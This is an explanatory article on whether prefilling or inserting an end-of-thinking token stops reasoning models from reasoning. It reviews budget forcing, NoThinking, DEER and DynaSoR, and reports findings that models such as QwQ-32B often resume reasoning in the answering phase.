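# Does inserting an end-of-thinking token stop a reasoning model from reasoning?

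## What is an end-of-thinking token, and why would inserting one stop the reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made these models widely known in 2024, and in 2025 several laboratories published reasoning models with weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 family. These models put their working in a thinking block, between an opening and a closing marker. The closing marker is the end-of-thinking token. In many models it is a slash and the word "think" inside angle brackets. Everything the model writes after it belongs to the answering phase, which a chat application shows as the reply.

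The reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A person who controls the text that goes into the model can try to skip the reasoning, or cut it short, by inserting the end-of-thinking token. This may not work, because the token does less than its name suggests.

### How the token gets its effect

A language model writes by repeating one step. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

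$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

and the software that runs the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The vocabulary of the Qwen3 models has 151,669 entries, according to Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and the end-of-thinking token is one of them. At each step inside the thinking block it has some probability, and the block ends when the software draws it. As Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, observe, this leaves the moment of stopping to the model and gives users no direct control over the amount of reasoning.

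When the model produces the token for the end of the whole response, the program stops running the model. The end-of-thinking token doesn't trigger a stop. A program may use it to split the output so that an application can hide the thinking, but the model's next step runs exactly like the one before, with the same weights and the whole vocabulary still available. An answer usually follows the token because training made answer-like text probable there.

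Developers give a model this habit in different ways. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes many attempts at problems with known answers, and training makes attempts more probable if a checker finds their final answer correct. QwQ-32B was trained largely this way. If the checker looks only at the final answer, the reward is the same whether the useful working comes before or after the closing token. A distilled model learns by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, most of them R1's own worked solutions.

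Hybrid models can answer with thinking on or off, using one set of weights. Qwen Team describe four stages of training for Qwen3 after its general training: fine-tuning on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, and reinforcement learning on general tasks. They distilled the smaller Qwen3 models from the larger ones. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, July 2025) also lists hybrid or adaptive models from Anthropic, Nvidia, ByteDance and Tencent.

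The model computes its next token from the text alone, and nothing in that text records who wrote which part. An inserted end-of-thinking token therefore affects the calculation just as a self-written one would, and it ought to make an answer more likely, though not certain. In most of the text that a pure reasoning model trained on, the token came before an answer but also after finished working that included the solution. When the token is inserted early, that solution is missing and the question is still unsolved, so the model may keep reasoning.

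### Three strings

The table uses a made-up question, "What is 17 × 24?", to show the full string when the model runs normally, when someone closes the thinking block in advance, and when someone cuts the thinking off partway.

| Part of the string | Normal response | Block closed in advance | Cut off midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and opening marker | supplied | supplied | supplied |
| Inside the thinking block | "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so 408. Wait, let me check that another way…" (model) | "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." (supplied) | "17 × 20 is 340 and" (model) |
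| End-of-thinking token | model | supplied | supplied |
| Answering phase, if all goes well | "The answer is 408." (model) | "The answer is 408." (model) | "The answer is 408." (model) |

Closing the block in advance is a form of prefilling, which means placing text at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue as if it had written it. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, call the supplied contents of the block "fake thoughts", which can be either empty or a stock sentence saying that the thinking is over. They add that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 use the same method for their official no-think modes. Unlike models trained only to reason first, these hybrid models have also been trained to answer without a chain of reasoning.

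Inserting the token partway through the reasoning is called early exit. It leaves the model some reasoning to build on, and it requires a rule for when to insert the token. Both interventions require access to the raw string, which vendors of closed models seldom give, so nearly all the direct evidence concerns open-weight models.

People insert the token for three reasons. The most obvious is to save computation, since the model has to run once for every token. Tan and colleagues measured an average of 1,453 tokens per question for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 11,155 on the AIME 2025, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. The second is to reduce delay, because the model generates tokens one at a time and the user waits for the whole thinking block before the answer begins. Zhu and Li name both computation and delay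 as obstacles to using reasoning models in products, especially when a model produces long, redundant reasoning for a trivial question. The third reason is scientific. If the same model answers the same questions with and without a thinking block, the difference in accuracy should measure what the thinking contributes, provided that the reasoning really stopped.

### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced budget forcing, the best-known early use of the token as a control, in *s1* (January 2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning distilled from a Google Gemini model, then controlled the length of the resulting model's thinking. If the thinking reaches a set limit, the software appends the end-of-thinking token, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". To prolong the thinking, the software suppresses the token when the model is about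 to close the block and appends "Wait" instead. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the word after "Wait" is appended and arrives at three.

Prolonging the thinking raised s1-32B's score on the AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The score stopped rising after about six suppressions, and suppressing the token too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Ringel and colleagues later tried up to three "Wait"s per question on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.7% on a cleaned-up GSM8K but barely changed on the AIME 2025 (36.4% to 36.8%). Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, combined the two directions by adding "Wait" until the thinking reached an exact number of tokens, and only then letting the end-of-thinking token through.

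Muennighoff and colleagues report that budget forcing gives perfect control when shortening reasoning, scoring 100% against 40% for stating a token limit in the prompt. The score is the share of evaluation runs whose compute stays within preset bounds, usually just an upper one. They count compute in thinking tokens, meaning tokens inside the thinking block, and the block ends wherever the software inserts the closing token. A model that kept reasoning in the answering phase would therefore still score 100%. The optional "Final Answer:" is a further, blunt push towards an answer, so when an experimenter uses it, a quick reply is no evidence that the end-of-thinking token is enough on its own.

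### NoThinking

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, April 2025) introduced NoThinking, a method that allows no thinking at all. It prefills a closed thinking block that contains only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The seven benchmarks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and the mathematics part of OlympiadBench), programming (LiveCodeBench) and formal theorem proving (MiniF2F and ProofNet).

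They scored the model by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. With $n$ samples for a problem, $c$ of them correct, this is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. On the two theorem-proving sets NoThinking matched normal thinking at every $k$ with 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five it fell behind at $k=1$ and caught up as $k$ grew. Over all seven, the saving ran from 2.0 to 5.1 times.

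In a second comparison, Ma and colleagues kept the number of tokens roughly equal. They ran NoThinking first, then used budget forcing to cut normal thinking off slightly below NoThinking's average length. On AMC 2023, at about 700 tokens, NoThinking scored 51.3 and thinking scored 28.9, but the thinking model often had to answer in the middle of its working. With around 3,500 tokens, thinking was ahead again at $k=1$.

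Sample outputs in the paper's appendix suggest that the model still reasons when its thinking block is closed, but does so in the answering phase. One AIME problem gives two equations in logarithms and asks for the product $xy$. With thinking on, the model wrote 6,099 tokens, many of them spent on an unnecessary numerical search. With the block closed, it skipped the searching and double-checking and wrote a step-by-step solution in 373 tokens. It applied the power rule to each equation, used the fact that $\log_x y$ and $\log_y x$ are reciprocals, and multiplied out to get 25.

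LiveCodeBench was the only benchmark where, according to Ma and colleagues, closing the thinking block did not significantly reduce token use. That is hard to reconcile with their own figure of at least a twofold saving everywhere. LiveCodeBench was also the only benchmark where thinking did better at $k=1$ even on a small budget.

In the sample prompts, the user's message in the NoThinking condition also asked for the answer "directly without any thinking process", while in the thinking condition it asked the model to think carefully and reason step by step. The experiment therefore changed both the instruction and the thinking block, so the savings can't be attributed to either change alone. The wording may matter a good deal. Tan and colleagues used a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning throughout, and when they closed the block of the same 32B model, they saved almost nothing.

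### Four meanings of "stopping"

Whether the model stopped reasoning in the logarithm example depends on which of four meanings of "reasoning" we use, and the research literature uses all four.

An empty thinking block is the weakest test of whether the model has stopped reasoning. The empty block is a feature of the text's format, and whoever inserts the token creates it. The logarithm response passes this test because its thinking block contains only one canned sentence and no working.

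A stricter test requires that the model write no second end-of-thinking token. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the token partway through the thinking and found that models sometimes continued for a while and then produced another one themselves, as if the thinking block had never closed. They call this a regenerated token, and they define the regeneration rate as $N_{\text{regen}}/N$, the share of all responses that contain one. A program can compute this rate without judging any content, but it misses cases where a model derives an answer step by step in the answering phase without writing a second end-of-thinking token. The logarithm response is one such case, so it passes this test too.

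The response fails if stopping means that the answer contains no visible inference. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measure this with a judge model that sees only the question and the text before the final answer. The judge looks for at least one inferential step, sound or not, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. A single short equation counts, but a lead-in like "Let me think about this" does not. Five human annotators agreed with the judge on an average of 98.8% of labels. Lei and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of responses that contain only the answer.

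Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a different standard in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*. They found that some models start reasoning again after a closed block, and they looked for signs such as backtracking, verification and phrases like "let me check". The tidy logarithm derivation would probably count as no thinking by that standard, but it is plainly reasoning by the standard of Lei and colleagues. The failure rates from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

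The last meaning is that the model does no internal computation towards the answer. This never literally happens, because every token requires a pass through all the model's layers. It is an open question how much multi-step work those passes can do without any written steps. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such work as reasoning absorbed into hidden states and attention patterns, which a reader can't directly access. If a model writes only "408" straight after a closed block, it might have recalled the product or worked it out internally. Lei and colleagues deliberately exclude such latent computation from their definition, and inserting the token gives no evidence of whether it occurs.

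An operator who only wants to reduce costs can count the tokens in the whole response and ignore these distinctions. A researcher who closes the thinking block to measure what thinking contributes needs to account for them, because if the model works out the derivation in its answer instead, the thinking will look less useful than it was.

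## What does a model do when its thinking is closed before it starts?

In May 2025 Zhu and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the NoThinking prefill on two mathematics benchmarks, the 1,319-question GSM8K test set and MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. They labelled by hand what the model wrote after the prefill. Each prompt contained the question and one instruction, to put the final answer immediately after the phrase "The final answer is", with no guidance on whether to work step by step. The closed thinking block, with its stock sentence, followed the prompt.

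The experimenters used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. They had only one response and one label per question, so they can't tell how often the model would have behaved differently on a second attempt.

### Three behaviours

Sometimes QwQ-32B answered at once. One GSM8K question asks how far a man runs in total if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's whole response was "The final answer is 540." Such responses averaged about 30 tokens, so few could have included even a short derivation. They show much less working than the 373-token logarithm solution that Ma and colleagues got from a distilled model with the same prefill.

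In other cases the model started thinking again and then wrote a second end-of-thinking token. The response looks like a normal one, with informal working, a closing token and a clean answer, except that the working comes after a block that is already closed. *Thought Manipulation* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this renewed thinking. The problem asks how many of a tower's 32 blocks are red if 4 are blue, twice as many are yellow and the rest are red. The closed block contained brief hints from another model instead of the stock sentence. The response still began "Okay, let's see here", worked out that 20 blocks were red, and then presented the solution again tidily.

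The third behaviour was to resume thinking without writing a second end-of-thinking token. Zhu and colleagues print a response about a choir that sings a 150-second song twice and a 240-second song once. The model adds 300 and 240, writes "Wait, let me check the total sum", confirms the result and answers 540 seconds, with no marker showing where the working ends.

| What QwQ-32B did after the closed block | GSM8K | MATH500 |
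|---|---|---|
| Answered at once | 948 (71.9%) | 118 (23.6%) |
| Thought again and wrote a second end-of-thinking token | 296 (22.4%) | 379 (75.8%) |
| Thought again without a second token | 75 (5.7%) | 3 (0.6%) |

Zhu and colleagues suspect that the second end-of-thinking token appears because QwQ-32B's training on the output format was incomplete. Next-token prediction may also explain it. A response that contains a long stretch of working and a result resembles the end of a thinking block, where the closing token usually came next in training. The counts fit this explanation. Among responses with renewed thinking, 379 of 382 contained a second token on MATH500, where the working tends to be longer, compared with 296 of 371 on GSM8K. But this pattern comes from only two benchmarks, and no one has tested the explanation directly.

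In a later revision of the paper, Zhu and colleagues merged the two kinds of renewed thinking into one category. GPT-4.1 labeled the responses first, and the researchers corrected ambiguous cases by hand. They counted backtracking, checking, trying alternatives and expressing doubt as thinking, but not a clean, textbook-style solution. On GSM8K, the revision has 970 immediate answers instead of 948, and 349 cases of renewed thinking instead of 371. This shift of 22 responses barely changes the overall proportions, but it is large relative to the third group, which has only 75 responses. On MATH500, the third group has three responses, too few to support any conclusion about accuracy or length.

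### Harder questions bring more renewed thinking

The share of immediate answers was 71.9% on GSM8K and 23.6% on MATH500. The revision adds AIME 2024, on which QwQ-32B answered only 2 of 30 questions immediately. Difficulty is the obvious explanation, though the benchmarks also differ in subject and answer format.

Liu and colleagues found that the MATH problems on which QwQ-32B thought again were harder on average. When the closed block contained hints from a small model, these problems had an average difficulty of 3.58 on the benchmark's scale of 1 to 5, against 2.96 for the others. Zhu and colleagues also found that when the model went on to think again, it was less confident about the supplied closing sentence and attended more to the question.

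*When to Continue Thinking* (2025), which appeared in the same month, describes similar behaviour under the name "Continue-Thinking" and treats it as an ability worth keeping. The paper's training method is meant to produce direct answers to easy questions and renewed reasoning on hard ones.

### What immediate answers cost

When QwQ-32B answered at once, it was usually wrong on GSM8K and wrong almost half the time on MATH500. Zhu and colleagues compared its accuracy on exactly the same questions with normal thinking:

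| Questions answered at once | Correct with normal thinking | Correct with the closed block |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (948) | 94.09% | 37.76% |
| MATH500 (118) | 99.15% | 52.54% |

The number of correct answers fell from 892 to 358 on GSM8K and from 117 to 62 on MATH500. Both columns cover the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the drop. The 52.54% on MATH500 is based on only 118 questions and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, but the drop is far larger than that.

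In the *QwQ-32B* model card, Qwen's developers had warned users to make sure the response begins with an opened thinking block, because empty thinking can degrade output quality.

The 118 questions the model answered at once were probably among the easier ones, because 99.15% is above the 88.5% that QwQ-32B with normal thinking solved across all of MATH500 in Liu and colleagues' separate test. Yet the model got 56 of them wrong when it didn't write out its working. An operator therefore can't take an immediate answer as a sign that the model didn't need to think.

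Zhu and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the model answered immediately or resumed thinking, so the accuracy of the immediate answers doesn't tell us how the model would have done if it had answered every question immediately. It might have done even worse on the questions that made it resume thinking. A result in the revision suggests this. The researchers blocked the model's attention to the question during generation, which turned 47 of the GSM8K cases into immediate answers, and only 16 (34%) were correct. But being unable to look back at the question could also have caused errors, so 34% may be too low an estimate.

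### Near-miss answers

Some of the wrong immediate answers were close to the right ones. Zhu and colleagues give two examples from QwQ-32B.

In the first, someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one litre, and adds the rest to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The remaining orange drink contains 6 litres of water and the pineapple drink contains 9 litres, so the mixture contains 15 litres of water, but the model answered 16.

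The second asks where the curve

$$(x, y) = (t^3 + 7,\; -3t^2 - 6t - 5)$$

passes at $t = 2$. The correct point is $(15, -29)$. The model answered $(15, -23)$, with the first coordinate right and the second wrong.

Zhu and colleagues interpret these answers as signs that the model calculated implicitly, without the checking needed to make the result precise. They suggest that in the first example it may have made an error in a single final addition. The model may instead have left out a step in both cases. If it ignored the spilled litre, the total would be $10 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 9 \approx 15.7$, which rounds to 16. If it subtracted 6 instead of $6t$, the second coordinate would be $-12 - 6 - 5 = -23$, which is exactly the answer it gave. These reconstructions are guesses about what happened inside the model, and two hand-picked examples aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

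In these examples, the model still probably did some of the calculation without writing it down. A model that had memorised the solution to the curve problem should have produced $-29$. A model that was guessing would be unlikely to get the first coordinate exactly right and then produce a second that matches the formula with one factor missing. The 358 correct GSM8K answers also suggest unwritten calculation, because the answers are free-form numbers that blind guessing would rarely get right. However, GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the model may have seen some of those questions in training.

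A limit on unwritten computation would also explain why the answers are so often wrong. QwQ-32B has 64 layers, and each new token gets one pass through them. When the model writes out its working, it can put an intermediate result into the text and read it back on later passes. If it answers at once, it has to keep every intermediate result in its internal state during the few passes it takes to write "The final answer is" and the number. A problem with several dependent steps gives it more chances to lose one. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers were close to correct, so it's unclear how much of the accuracy loss comes from dropped steps and how much from answers that were far off.

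### Does renewed thinking keep accuracy and save tokens?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that when QwQ-32B thinks again, it is about as accurate as normal but writes considerably less. If so, the prefill would be useful even when it fails to stop the reasoning, because the model would reason more concisely.

On GSM8K, accuracy held up when the model resumed thinking. The May version reports an overall accuracy of 53.28% with the prefill and an average length of 999 tokens. That accuracy is consistent with a total of 1,297 questions, made up of the 948 immediate answers and the 349 cases that the revision counts as renewed thinking. Subtracting the immediate answers leaves about 333 correct out of 349, or 95%, with an average length of roughly 3,600 tokens across those 349 cases.

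The saving is more doubtful because it depends on an unusually long baseline. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, responses with normal thinking averaged 5,227 tokens on GSM8K and 9,549 on MATH500. Liu and colleagues ran a compressed version of the same model with random sampling and measured 1,791 and 4,537. Renewed thinking, at 3,600 tokens, is about twice as long as their GSM8K figure. The 349 questions were probably harder than the average GSM8K question, which would account for part of the difference.

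Greedy decoding may have inflated the baseline. Qwen advises against it for this model because it can cause endless repetition, and a response stuck in a loop would have continued to Zhu and colleagues' limit of 20,480 tokens. If about 18% of the GSM8K responses had looped and the rest had averaged the same length as Liu and colleagues' responses, the overall average would be 5,227 tokens. But looping may not be the whole explanation. Koh and colleagues also used greedy decoding, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and their normal QwQ-32B responses averaged 5,504 tokens over five benchmarks that include the AIME and graduate-level science questions. It is still odd that the average was nearly as long on grade-school word problems alone.

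The revision's most striking example comes from another model, Qwen3-32B. On the GSM8K questions where it thought again, its average length fell from 4,104 tokens without the prefill to 735 with it. There were only 30 such questions, and it answered 28 of them (93.33%) correctly in both cases.

Liu and colleagues' own test of QwQ-32B with an empty thinking block is a better guide to the savings, because they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, close to the 0.6 that Qwen recommends, and ran each comparison three times. Their figures cover all responses together, whether or not the model thought again:

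| Benchmark | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, empty block | Tokens, normal | Tokens, empty block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.3% | 95.1% | 1,791 | 1,552 |
| MATH500 | 88.5% | 80.4% | 4,537 | 4,321 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 13,661 | 12,085 |

The empty block reduced QwQ-32B's token use on GSM8K by 13% with almost no loss of accuracy. On MATH500, it reduced token use by 5%, and accuracy fell by eight percentage points. On the AIME, which has only 30 problems, it reduced token use by 12%, and accuracy fell by 30 points. A few immediate wrong answers could explain some of the lost accuracy, but the average lengths show that the model still reasoned at length on most questions. In the same experiments, by contrast, the empty block made distilled models' output much shorter on most benchmarks.

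The two groups' results differed most on GSM8K, where the same model with a closed block scored 53.28% in one experiment and 95.1% in the other. Zhu and colleagues' prompt specified the words that should introduce the final answer, and a model can follow that instruction by writing those words immediately. Their block also contained a sentence declaring the thinking finished, whereas Liu and colleagues' was empty. The experiments also used different decoding, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. The prompt is a plausible cause, because Koh and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, also with an empty block, and QwQ-32B lost only 3.4 points on average over their five benchmarks. The finding that it answered 71.9% of GSM8K questions at once therefore applies to one prompt and one way of decoding, and immediate answers could be much rarer with a different prompt.

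## What happens when a model is cut off in the middle of its thinking?

A model has no reasoning to build on when its thinking block is closed in advance. Early exit, which cuts the model off partway through its thinking, looks like an easier case because the model has already done some of the reasoning, and the software can wait to insert the end-of-thinking token until the model seems close to an answer.

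Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, tested how early a model can be cut off and still answer correctly. They let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B finish its reasoning, split the text into chunks at words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", kept the first 20% to 90% of the chunks and appended the end-of-thinking token. On AIME 2024, the model could answer about 75% of the questions correctly from at least one cut-off point. On MATH500, with only the first 20% of the chunks, it still correctly answered 60.8% of the questions it had got right with its full reasoning. The best place to cut varied from question to question, so a fixed limit, as in budget forcing, will be too long for some questions and too short for others.

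### DEER: stop when a trial answer is confident

Yang and colleagues' method, DEER, looks for a stopping point while the model is still reasoning:

1. The model reasons normally until it writes "Wait", which often marks the start of a check or a new approach.
2. The software replaces "Wait" with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a short trial answer.
3. The software computes the model's confidence in the trial answer. If the answer has $n$ tokens, this is the average of the highest probability at each step,

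$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, p(a_i = v \mid \text{question, reasoning so far, prompt, } a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

4. If $C$ exceeds a threshold, usually 0.95, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token and the model writes its reply. Otherwise the software restores the original text and the model goes on reasoning until the next "Wait".

A three-token trial answer with top probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92 has a confidence of 0.96 and would end the thinking. The software removes the trial answer before inserting the end-of-thinking token, so when the model starts its reply, the text contains the unfinished reasoning and the token but not the trial answer.

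In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Yang and colleagues report 31% to 43% shorter output on four distilled models, with average accuracy up by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In the published version (2026), they report 19.1% to 80.1% shorter reasoning across 11 models and 10 benchmarks. But they had already noticed in 2025 that appending the end-of-thinking token did not reliably stop QwQ-32B from reasoning, and that the model's output contained more than one such token.

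### DynaSoR: stop when trial answers agree

DynaSoR comes from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*. It asks for trial answers at regular intervals, for example every 64 tokens, by adding a sentence such as "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and a prompt for the final answer. The software records each answer, deletes the probe and lets the reasoning continue. It then calculates how many of the last $w$ answers match the newest one, $y_k$:

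$$C_k = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_k].$$

The software stops the model when this share reaches a threshold. The software ignores trial answers that contain hesitant words like "wait" or "hmm". Fu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 used a median of 2,700 tokens on AMC 2023 questions, although it could usually give the correct answer after a median of 830.

The published version of DynaSoR ends the generation at its stopping point, because the last probe has already supplied an answer. For their September 2026 study, Koh and colleagues instead inserted the end-of-thinking token at that point and let the model write a full reply, so that they could compare DynaSoR with DEER. Their version probed every 256 tokens and stopped after three matching answers in a row. Its failures are evidence about the inserted token, not about the original DynaSoR.

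### How good are the stopping signals?

Neither confidence nor agreement proves that the reasoning is complete. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) argues that repeated agreement shows only that the current answer persists under the same probe. Early in the reasoning, that answer may be a placeholder elicited by the probe, and a differently worded probe can produce a different answer. Fu and colleagues had assumed that the probe's exact wording didn't matter much.

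Confidence has a similar weakness. *GLOBE* (2026) found that among answers that passed a confidence test, accuracy fell from 78% to 45% beyond 800 tokens of reasoning, while average confidence stayed near 0.80. Later tests probably include a larger share of hard questions, but a fixed threshold doesn't correct for that. Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident, so in addition to the confidence test, DEER requires them to write the end-of-thinking token themselves after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH500 and found that whether the model wrote the token predicted accuracy better than confidence did.

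In their main case, Koh and colleagues ran DEER on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with the 500 questions of MATH500. The signal was fairly good, since the trial answer was correct in 382 of 426 early exits (90%), but the model still often resumed reasoning.

### Spurious termination

Koh and colleagues give a clear example of the failure. The question asks the model to add up the proper divisors of 284 (the divisors smaller than the number itself), then to do the same with the result. The 14B model worked out that the proper divisors of 284 add up to 220, and that those of 220 add up to 284. DEER ended the thinking at that point, after 1,090 tokens, when the model had already written the correct answer.

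The model then wrote "Wait a second, that's interesting", noted that 220 and 284 are amicable numbers, and redid both calculations. It gave 284 as its final answer, wrote a second end-of-thinking token, and wrote out the whole solution again in tidy steps. The answering phase took 760 tokens, compared with 371 when the model was allowed to finish thinking.

After the thinking block closes, text that looks like reasoning can continue into the answering phase until another end-of-thinking token appears. Koh and colleagues call this spurious termination and measure how often it happens with the regeneration rate, $N_{\text{regen}}/N$. The denominator includes responses in which the model closed the block itself before DEER could act, so the rate can look low simply because DEER seldom intervened.

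The overall rate for the 14B model with DEER on MATH500 was 19.8%. Koh and colleagues also report the rate for each of the three ways the thinking could end. The counts below are calculated from their percentages and totals. Thinking was limited to 60% of a total budget of 16,384 tokens.

| How the thinking ended | Responses | With a regenerated token |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the end-of-thinking token itself | 51 | 0 |
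| DEER inserted it after a confident trial answer | 426 | 94 (22.1%) |
| The software inserted it at the token limit | 23 | 5 (21.7%) |

Koh and colleagues also ran four models without early exit on all 2,087 questions of their five benchmarks, and none wrote a second end-of-thinking token after closing the block itself. The 51 responses alone would be weak evidence that the rate is exactly zero. The 23 responses at the token limit amount to budget forcing without the optional "Final Answer:", and about a fifth of them did not switch cleanly to the answer.

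### The more thinking is cut, the more often it resumes

For each early exit, Koh and colleagues compared the length of the thinking with its length when the same model ran uninterrupted. The share removed is

$$1 - \frac{\text{thinking tokens before the exit}}{\text{thinking tokens without early exit}}.$$

In the divisor example this is about 48%. On MATH500 the regeneration rate was low when DEER removed less than 20% of the thinking, and rose to about 40% when DEER removed 90% to 100%.

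This pattern fits next-token prediction, since half-finished working is likely to be followed by more working. Regeneration is also more common when the trial answer is wrong. On MATH500, QwQ-32B regenerated the token after 76.6% of exits with a wrong trial answer and about 35% of those with a correct one.

The comparison is uncontrolled, however, because DEER determined where to cut. Questions on which it removed 95% of the thinking differ from those on which it removed 10%, and those differences may also affect the regeneration rate. A cleaner test would cut the same reasoning at several points. Yang and colleagues did this in their first experiment but scored only whether the answers were correct.

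The amount of thinking removed can't fully explain the regeneration rate either. On MATH500, DynaSoR left the 14B model almost as much thinking on average as DEER did (1,615 tokens against 1,664), but the regeneration rate was 35.8% with DynaSoR and 19.8% with DEER. DEER stops the model at a break between chunks, whereas DynaSoR probes at fixed intervals and can stop it in the middle of a sentence or calculation, which may make it harder for the model to switch cleanly to the answer.

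These results also weaken Yang and colleagues' evidence that 20% of the reasoning is often enough, since they used the same 14B model. If the model kept reasoning after the inserted token, a correct answer doesn't show that the first 20% of the chunks contained all the reasoning it needed.

### Before and after the regenerated token

To find out what the model was doing in these responses, Koh and colleagues split each answering phase at the last regenerated token and counted the tokens and occurrences of "Wait" before and after it. The table gives medians for the 14B model with DEER. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

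| Benchmark | Responses with a regenerated token | Tokens before it | Tokens after it | "Wait" before | "Wait" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44 | 396 | 208 | 2 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 99 | 836 | 405 | 3 | 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 9 | 574 | 565 | 2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 8 | 4,674 | 463 | 22 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 18 | 568 | 393 | 2 | 0 |

The text after the regenerated token looks like an ordinary reply. It is a few hundred tokens long on every benchmark, and the median number of "Wait"s is zero. The text before the token varies much more and is longest on the AIME, where questions normally need the most thinking, though the AIME figures come from only eight responses.

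Koh and colleagues also compared these lengths with the model's uninterrupted output. Across 168 early exits on the five benchmarks, the length of the text before the regenerated token correlated with the number of thinking tokens DEER had removed (0.67), and the length after it correlated with the length of the model's normal answer (0.71). The model seems to have resumed roughly the reasoning that DEER cut off, then written roughly the reply it would have written anyway. But pooling easy and hard benchmarks could produce part of both correlations, since the model tends to think longer and write longer answers on hard questions.

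The position of the final answers supports the same conclusion. The prompt included an instruction to box the answer with a typesetting command that a program can find. When the 14B model finished its thinking normally on MATH500, the thinking ended with a boxed answer in 78% of responses. Among the responses with a regenerated token, none had a boxed answer before the inserted token, but 93% had one immediately before the regenerated token, so the usual ending of the thinking appeared in the answering phase instead.

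On GPQA-Diamond, the match is less exact. Normal thinking ended with a boxed answer in 9% of responses, but the text before the regenerated token ended with one in 94%. The inserted token may have moved the model towards the format of a reply without stopping it from reasoning. A boxed answer after a long stretch of working may then have made another end-of-thinking token likely.

### Could it be a formatting slip?

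The regenerated token might only be a formatting mistake. The model may move on to its answer when the software inserts the first token, then later write a second one because it never learned the format properly. Zhu and colleagues suspected that QwQ-32B's format training was incomplete, and Yang and colleagues guessed that the cause was how its reinforcement learning rewarded correct formatting.

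Such a slip wouldn't explain why the text before the second token contains so many "Wait"s, or why it gets longer when DEER removes more thinking. Koh and colleagues also kept the model from writing a second token by setting the token's probability to zero throughout the answering phase, using the same 14B model and the same DEER exits. The average answering phase grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens, and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%. Blocking a stray token should have changed the rest of the response very little, so the second token seems to help the model finish its renewed reasoning and start the reply.

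The slip remains a good explanation for some responses. Among the 14B model's responses with a regenerated token, 165 of 178 contained "Wait" with DEER, but only 216 of 348 did with DynaSoR. On GSM8K, the DynaSoR responses had a median of 216 tokens before the regenerated token and 224 after it, with no "Wait" on either side. They look more like a short worked solution written out twice than resumed deliberation. "Spurious termination" is probably too strong a name for all of these cases, although a short solution may still contain reasoning that the model needed.

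Both explanations can be true of the same response. The reasoning can be real even if the habit of ending it with another end-of-thinking token comes from training on the format. Koh and colleagues attribute much of QwQ-32B's behaviour to such a learned pattern. They found that strengthening a model's attention to the inserted token reduced regeneration less in QwQ-32B than in the 14B distilled model.

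The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for resumed reasoning is indirect. They infer it from length, marker words, the position of boxed answers and the effects of their interventions. They can't observe the model's internal state after the inserted token well enough to say whether it is still "thinking", and they don't have full access to the training data.

### Reasoning without a second token

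The regeneration rate misses any response in which the model resumes its reasoning but never writes a second end-of-thinking token. One MATH500 question asks how many positive two-digit integers are factors of both 100 and 150. After DEER closed the thinking, the 14B model found the right numbers, 10, 25 and 50, but then kept rechecking whether 50 has two digits until it reached the 8,192-token limit for the answering phase, without giving a boxed answer. Koh and colleagues' measure counts this response as free of spurious termination.

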